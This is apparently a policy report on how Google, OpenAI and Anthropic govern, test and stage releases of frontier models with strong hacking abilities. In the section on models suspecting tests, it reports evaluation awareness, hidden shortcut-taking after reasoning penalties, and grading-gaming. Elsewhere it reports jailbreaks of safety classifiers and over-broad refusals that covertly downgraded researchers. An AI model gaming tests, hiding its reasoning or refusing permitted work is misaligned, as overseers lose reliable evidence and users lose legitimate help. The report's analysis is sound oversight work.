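| Possible exceptions | Fewer tests before a small release to trusted testers | Weaker requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Higher risk than Anthropic recommends for the industry, if competitors' models pose it anyway |

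### Training and first internal use

While a model is in training, the developer's research leaders decide whether to continue. Google runs quick checks on new versions, and more thorough checks if a version has gained important abilities. A model that crosses a misuse threshold can stay in training as long as Google considers its weights well enough protected, because that protection keeps hackers from getting the model and misusing it.

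OpenAI has added controls at this stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and that training stops automatically if monitoring shows that a model has got online. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

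OpenAI began tightening its controls that summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the change to a security incident involving Hugging Face and early signs that an unreleased model called Astra was dangerously good at hacking. Constantin reported that the new monitoring needs about 20% more computing, so safety measures at this stage require extra resources even when no customer is waiting for the model.

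In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run" (reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward). OpenAI was still working out how to turn this into a rule.

Employees can start using a model as soon as it works, and the frameworks require much less at this point than before a public release. Google promises to do its main assessment of dangerous abilities before the first external deployment, so staff may use a model before the company has finished testing it. Google requires safeguards against misuse "only for external deployment", because it thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to guard against misuse by its own employees.

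Google is stricter about "high-risk internal deployments", such as using a model to automate AI research or build the company's security systems. If the model has reached one of the thresholds for AI research or loss of control, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before using it in these ways.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the framework's attention to internal use a big improvement. But the commentary objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never specified how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

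Anthropic's main promise about internal models is to report on them. If it determines that one poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than any model it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, which may be well after its staff began using the model.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

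A developer will underestimate a model if its testers give it worse tools and less computing time than determined users will. Google therefore tries to give its models similar help during tests. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, in case a model crosses a critical level before the next full assessment.

Google makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect outsiders to try harder than its own staff, so it can check whether its own research has sped up. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on Google's latest flagship model, concluded that AI was automating some parts of the work but had caused "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

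OpenAI's Astra is an example of a model that crossed a threshold. On August 7, 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI ran more tests and confirmed the result on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

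Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release, and OpenAI had to halt development until it had defined them. OpenAI still released the model, and an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in mid-November. A developer can therefore release a model that reaches even the highest threshold, but it must add safeguards first, and it decides when they are good enough.

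### What a safety case looks like

Google's safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, checking users' identities and paying outsiders to find weaknesses. If a model reaches a critical level, Google must also write a safety case, which it defines as "an assessable argument" that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

Suppose a model can give hackers serious help, and Google wants to offer it to everyone. The safety case would start from the claim that the release will not make a severe cyberattack much more likely. Google could support this claim with four others, each with its own evidence:

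1. The model refuses almost all requests for help with an attack, even disguised ones. Hired testers have spent weeks trying to trick it.
2. The company catches most people who get past the refusals. Its monitoring found most of the attacks that staff staged as a test.
3. Nobody can easily steal the weights. Security specialists have tried to break in.
4. Hackers can already get similar help from a competitor's model. Google has run the same tests on that model.

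Writing the argument down lets a reviewer challenge each part of it. If 1,000 hackers try to misuse the model and it refuses 99% of them, ten get through. If monitoring catches 90% of those, one succeeds. But the ten are probably the most skilled, so they are also likely to be better at hiding. If monitoring catches only half of them, five succeed. A reviewer could also object that the fourth claim stops being true as soon as the competitor improves its safeguards.

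OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate from the records of thousands of similar valves, but developers have no such records for a model with new abilities. Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also gives no figure for an "acceptable" risk, so two reviewers could disagree about whether the same safety case justifies releasing a model.

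### Outside testers and the final decision

All three companies let outsiders examine their models. Google commissioned independent tests of Argon for the main dangers. OpenAI has gone further by inviting four organizations that study AI models (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of results. Such rules make testers less likely to soften their findings to keep their access.

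Anthropic's detailed rules for choosing outside reviewers exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company and require approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to protect the company's public mission. But a full outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a risk report covers a model past the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The review may also come late, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report and sent it to the board and the trust. Anthropic then has another week to give it to the reviewers, who have 30 days to comment.

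The outsiders in these arrangements can embarrass a company or persuade it to wait, but they have no veto. The final decision is an executive one:

- **Anthropic.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. The board and the trust must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends largely on competitors' models being just as risky.
- **OpenAI.** A Safety Advisory Group of employees makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board can reverse the decision.
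- **Google.** The "appropriate governance function" decides. Google promises legal, compliance and safety reviews, but doesn't specify who makes the decision or who can overrule it.

The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls Google's new section on governance "thin". The section is also vaguer than Google's account of its earlier review process, in which a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. When Google's reviewers opposed Bard's launch in 2023, Jen Gennai and her superiors each had a part in the decision. The public still doesn't know exactly who overruled whom, and the current framework would not make that clearer.

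### How Google released Gemini 4 Argon

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new model on September 30, 2026, and said it would be "rolling out soon". At first, only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts could use it. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Google wanted to keep the model from hackers, gave the US government early access, and planned to gather testers' feedback before a wider release. Anthropic had earlier restricted Claude Mythos Preview in a similar way.

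Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu announced that Argon was available to everyone.

Safety explains the first step well. Argon was unusually good at finding and fixing software flaws, and the people who defend computer systems could use it before criminals could. If Google had only wanted to limit demand, it would have had little reason to start with defenders. Defenders can find many flaws in a two-week head start, but organizations often take longer than that to install the repairs.

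The next step looks more commercial. Kanchwala reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google said it would then admit businesses that pay to use its programming interface and subscribers to AI Ultra, its premium plan. Paying customers are somewhat easier to identify, which helps Google close abusive accounts, but a subscription fee does little to keep out criminals, who can also pay. The fee also limits the number of users and brings in money, which is useful when computing power is scarce.

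Google also had reasons to hurry and to look careful. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, noted that Google's top range had gone a long time without a new model. By announcing Argon early, Google could show investors and customers that it had caught up, before it had to serve every customer. In June, the US government had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend two public models, and Google's chief executive had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House the day before the announcement. A cautious release therefore also helped Google avoid trouble with the government.

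Gemini 4 Carbon followed on October 28, and Google's reasons for limiting access to it are less clear. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, ranked it first on its index while only selected users had access. Google may have restricted Carbon for the same reasons as Argon, or it may have lacked the processors to run a large new model for everyone.

Google can also skip the full assessment of dangerous abilities when it releases a model only to "a small number of trusted testers", if the governance function accepts the risk. This exception applies even to a model that has reached a critical level. A few carefully chosen testers can do less damage than the public, and Google may need their help to finish the assessment, but these first outside users may get the model before the main safety tests are complete.

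Google has nevertheless improved since it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It published a report of more than 90 pages on Argon in the same month as the model. It also showed restraint under pressure from competitors, which it had failed to do in early 2023. But it held Argon back for only 13 days, whereas almost three years passed between its announcement of Meena and the arrival of ChatGPT.

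### Promises that a company can rewrite

A company that writes its own rules can change them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection, whatever its competitors did and even if it had to stop development. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not follow alone.

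Anthropic argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It said that if one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. No competitor slowed down when Anthropic held back the first Claude, which lends this argument some support.

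But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it faced the hard case the promise was meant for. A public promise to stop ties a company's hands, in CSET's terms, and puts some pressure on competitors to make the same promise. Anthropic could have kept the commitment until a real conflict arose and then defended an exception in public.

Anthropic did keep a narrower commitment. If it develops a model past its AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead", which is close to Hinton's defence of Google. Outsiders would struggle to tell if Anthropic broke this commitment, because it depends on what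 the company believes about its competitors' secret work.

In return, Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months and shows the full text to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading. In April it clarified that it might still pause in other circumstances. These measures make its decisions easier to check but don't commit it to any particular decision.

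On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the organizers also cited the February change. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, ranging from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably had different objections.

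The criticism is fair in that Anthropic had gained trust, employees and investors partly through its reputation for caution. But OpenAI and Google are no more tightly bound. OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked the provision to competitive pressure. Google treats a competitor's weaker safeguards as a reason to think that its own release adds little risk.

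Each of these provisions is reasonable for a single decision, because withholding a model prevents little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. But together they can lower every developer's standards. One company could release a risky model, a second could cite it to justify releasing a slightly riskier one, and the first could then cite the second. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 raised the same problem on a smaller scale.

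Companies can also change a threshold. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In the fifth, it decided that dramatically faster progress than would have happened without AI was not enough for a model to cross the AI research threshold if the overall pace was steady or slowing. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that this had proved difficult to define. That may well be true, but a developer that redefines a threshold as its models approach it will always be suspected of doing so for convenience.

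### Models that suspect a test

Even a company that never changed its rules would have to rely on its tests, and so assume that a model behaves much the same way in tests as in ordinary use. That assumption has become harder to defend. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The paper reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

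A model that detects signs that it is being tested might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. Google looked for both awareness of testing and deliberate underperformance when it assessed Argon's knowledge of dangerous weapons.

Developers learn of such suspicions partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. But training can make this reasoning less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone who read only the reasoning. However, the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

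Dragan and Popa also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though it occasionally tried to game its grading during training. The lack of sabotage is good news, but it would be more convincing if Google could show that Argon did not recognize the situations as tests.

The 96% figure doesn't prove that Claude Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because it suspected it was being tested. It might also suspect this when working for real customers, in which case its behavior in tests could still be a fair guide. A developer can check this during a restricted release by counting how often the model mistakes real work for a test. If it rarely does, its good behavior in tests is much weaker evidence that it is safe to release.

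## What happened when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not offer the model to the public. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations so they could repair their systems first. Nine weeks later, it released a similar model to everyone, with safeguards.

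Developers usually publish a system card when they start selling a model. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) of more than 240 pages for Mythos Preview, although very few people outside the company could use the model. In it, Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, had not required it to withhold the model. Withholding it anyway speaks well of Anthropic's judgment, but no rule commits the company to do the same next time.

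### What the tests found

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its best earlier model. One test, CyberGym, measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from descriptions of them. Mythos Preview succeeded at the first attempt in 83% of the 1,507 tasks, and Opus 4.6 in 67%. Mythos Preview also solved all 35 hacking puzzles that Anthropic took from another test, Cybench, in each of ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was now too easy to be informative.

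The difference was larger for exploits. Anthropic gave its models crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an older version of the Firefox browser, and asked them to build a working exploit. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it reliably and could use four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use one. But Anthropic had left out some of the browser's defenses, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws in the next version. The test therefore measured one difficult step of an attack rather than the ability to break into an up-to-date browser.

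Outside testers also found a big improvement and clear limits. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours, though nobody was defending the network. The model failed in a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment.

The most worrying evidence came from real software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

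The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that the case differed from GPT-2 because OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 without knowing what people would do with it, whereas Anthropic could name the danger. He wrote that if Anthropic had released the model, anyone with a credit card could have obtained exploits for "essentially all the software on Earth". The outside tests don't quite support that claim, but the basic contrast is right, because Anthropic had found specific software flaws that the programs' makers could fix.

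Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but its own staff had been using the model since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage its internal systems, which it had never done before. It then used the model extensively in its daily work.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access. Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block them, because defenders often have to do the same things as attackers.

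Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. Once that ran out, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Much of the internet depends on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

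On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic had planned the expansion with its partners, the security industry and the US government.

Besides giving partners access, Anthropic scanned open-source projects itself. Its models list possible flaws, and one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce each flaw and judges how serious it is. Anthropic or the firm then reports it privately to the project's maintainers. Some maintainers prefer to get reports immediately, without this check. Details normally stay secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch is released to give users time to install it.

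Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded some of the figures from May, which allows a comparison:

| Open-source software only | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
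| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models as well as by Mythos Preview. The outside firms had checked only 6,376 of the possible flaws, about one in six, and confirmed 94% of those. That percentage is a little high because it counts flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix.

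### A dispute over the number of repairs

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the number of repairs at only 217 and called the result "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026) repeated the lower figure for the security industry in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has some commercial interest in the subject.

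Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that both were correct. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while the figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a patch, whether or not the maintainers replied. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, and outsiders cannot see those fixes.

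VulnCheck also reported that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. That doesn't show the others were harmless, because the project aimed to repair flaws before attackers found them.

Its criticism of the burden on maintainers is stronger. According to Cornelißen, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours checking five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed. One was real, and it was minor. VulnCheck also looked at 34 later reports to curl that are now public. The maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and not yet judged nine. Curl can't represent all 680 projects, but every false report takes time that maintainers could spend fixing real flaws.

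Anthropic has largely accepted this point. On May 22, it wrote in an initial update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered free scans to projects that ask for them. The next month, Anthropic lowered some of its totals because many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

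### Unauthorized users on the first day

Bloomberg reported that members of a private chat group outside the program started using Mythos Preview on the day it was announced (summarized in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak at another company to guess where the model was hosted. They had used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks after the announcement.

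Anthropic replied that it was investigating. It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its outside suppliers or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies. He also thought China must already have broken in, but this was a guess. Nobody has reported that the group obtained the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

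The incident is still embarrassing, because Anthropic was monitoring use of the model. It was looking for dangerous requests, such as attempts to build a computer worm, and may have missed intruders who made none. A developer that restricts access also has to check who is using the model, including anyone who gets access through its suppliers, and this gets harder with every partner it adds.

### Danger, publicity or scarce computing power?

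Sam Altman of OpenAI called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and critics had accused his own company of much the same over GPT-2. The security expert Bruce Schneier's criticism is harder to dismiss. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking everyone to trust it without seeing the details.

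Anthropic replies that publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. It does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. When it later reveals the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic did not invent the flaw afterward. This partly answers Schneier, but a fingerprint does not show whether a flaw is serious.

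The two sides disagree less about the model's ability than they seem to. Anthropic wrote that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, but not the most sophisticated ones, and could not exploit them as well as Mythos Preview could. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of the browser. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Mozilla and the institute are outside Anthropic, so the danger was not just a marketing invention, though Anthropic also got a great deal of publicity from it.

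A shortage of computing power may also have influenced the decision. When Anthropic released the public version in June, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and said it would restore that access when it had enough capacity. It was probably short of computing power in April as well. But a company that only wanted to save computing power could have charged more or kept a waiting list, and would have had no reason to restrict customers to security work. The shortage more likely meant that Anthropic gave up less by withholding the model, because it could not have served everyone anyway.

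The restriction put organizations outside the program at a disadvantage. The named partners were mostly large American companies with their own security staff, while Lindner expected smaller companies to have the most trouble keeping up with attackers who use AI. In June, when about 200 organizations had access, Anthropic conceded that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It offered those without access Claude Security, a scanning product that runs on its public models. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, so a lot of useful defensive work did not require Mythos.

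### One model with two names

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Anthropic said the two are the same underlying model, about as capable as Mythos Preview or slightly better, at less than half the price. Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's safeguards against hacking.

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. If a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user receives a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also began keeping all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

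Anthropic had invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on any subject. They found none in over 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic admitted that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch the people using them before they did much harm.

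Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly Anthropic went from finding no safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly. The change was even more abrupt than Axios suggested, because on June 2, one week before the release, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built the safeguards it needed. When it launched Fable 5, it credited months of improvement, which doesn't explain what changed in the last week.

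Part of the answer is probably that Anthropic accepted less precise safeguards. In the June 2 post, it said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. A week later, it said it had deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards too broad, so that most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. This let it release the model sooner, but left students, doctors and scientists with harmless questions worse off.

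*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% on the questions it answered but 56% if its refusals counted as mistakes. The safeguards behind these refusals also made it harder for independent testers to measure what the model could do.

In October, Anthropic replaced the division between partners and everyone else with three levels of access for security professionals. Each level gives them advanced models with fewer blocks, and they can apply for the level that fits their work.

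### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5's system card also disclosed that Anthropic would switch users to a less capable model, without telling them, if they used Fable 5 for some kinds of advanced AI development, such as building their own AI (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

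Secrecy can make a safeguard work better, because a user who sees a block can try another wording. But a researcher who does not know that a weaker model wrote part of an experiment may draw false conclusions from it. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a long technical document. People determined to evade the safeguard could still learn of it there, but ordinary users would probably never read about it.

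Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule. He wrote that the laboratory with the best model should not use it to develop more advanced AI, but that everyone else should be able to. He thought this would, by definition, stop the frontier from advancing, though a competitor could still use the model to overtake its maker. Anthropic's limit might have slowed dangerous research, but Howard had reason to be suspicious of it, because it also slowed Anthropic's competitors while the company's own staff had been using Mythos Preview in their research since February.

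On June 10, a day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make these safeguards visible. The limit remained in place, but researchers would now know when it affected them.

### The government intervenes

Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in a statement that the order covered even its own foreign employees (quoted in Willison, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

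The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's earlier tests had looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on everything, so the discovery does not contradict them. It does show that finding no universal jailbreak is a weak guarantee against narrower ones.

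Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the government lifted the order on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* noted that such approvals had no set process. Until then, Anthropic had consulted the government about widening access, but the order showed that the government could also cut off access, even for the public.

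OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records that the National Security Agency and other government agencies used Mythos despite warnings from the Pentagon. Officials are therefore not entirely neutral when they decide who else may have such a model.

### What the nine weeks bought

Anthropic's clearest gain was time to build safeguards. In April it had no adequate way to stop the public from using the model for attacks. By June it had classifiers that kept the model from making any progress on Anthropic's own hacking tests, although those tests did not include attempts to get around the classifiers. The Amazon researchers' discovery suggests that the safeguards were still imperfect, but hackers had to get past protections that a release in April would have lacked.

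Nobody knows how many attacks the delay prevented. Public models could have found some of the same flaws, and criminals might have needed months to make use of the others. The intruders' apparent good behavior reveals little about what organized criminals would have done, because the intruders were a small group of curious users. The benefit of the delay also depended on other companies not offering similar abilities, and Anthropic expected many of them to do so within six to twelve months.

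Anthropic's partners used the time to look for flaws, and after about a month they had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, published over five times as many patches as usual in one release. But Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

The benefit for open-source software was much smaller. By eighteen days before Fable 5's release, the maintainers of all the projects Anthropic had contacted had patched a total of 97 flaws, about a third as many as Mozilla had fixed in Firefox alone. They had made more than 500 further patches by November, after the public release. Mozilla employed engineers who could repair its product at once, while many volunteer maintainers had barely begun when the nine weeks ended.

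## How long before others catch up?

Withholding a dangerous model prevents misuse only while nobody else offers the same ability. If withholding prevents *h* units of harm a month and a competitor needs *T* months to catch up (the catch-up time), the developer prevents at most about *h* × *T* units of harm, however long it waits.

Some benefits of withholding a model last even after other developers catch up. Software repaired in the meantime stays repaired, which was the point of Project Glasswing. Some harm also depends on the developer's reach. A start-up with a copy of LaMDA, for example, could not have put it into Google Assistant.

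Security fixes protect only people who have installed them, though. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

### What counts as catching up

A competitor can match a model's benchmark score, its dangerous ability or its price, and the dates may be far apart.

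The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open model, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method and found that GLM-5.2 had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so the 3.4 months are the time it took to match an older model. Nobody can calculate the lag for the newest closed model until an open model has matched it.

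Price matters because an attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts with a cheaper model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, cost 28 cents. At those prices, $1,000 would cover 80 tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 or about 3,500 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

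### The measured gap

The leading developers of closed models are close in capability. By Globaia's count, based on Epoch AI's data, the record for overall capability has passed from one company to another 12 times since March 2023, or roughly every four months.

Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI measures the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. It assumes that the chance of success depends only on *θ* − *δ* and is 50% when the two are equal, then finds the values that best fit the results. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each ±28, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12 times as high.

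| Source | Comparison | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | The same index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
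| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's four months correspond to a gap of 8 points on its index, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points according to Tech Jack Solutions. But Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. The estimates are uncertain partly because scores rise in jumps as companies release new models. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the estimated lag depends on whether you compare a model with the next one above it, the next one below it, or a line fitted through all of them.

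It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. In 2025, AISI estimated the gap in hacking at 6 to 10 months, so by its estimates that gap has since narrowed. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the overall gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

### When benchmarks mislead

Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro appeared about two months behind, a quarter of CAISI's figure. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

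Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much the gap between models can depend on the test. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, wrote that it typically matched or trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the usual benchmarks, though he also found it brittle. Britain's AISI and the US CAISI then tested whether it could turn known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

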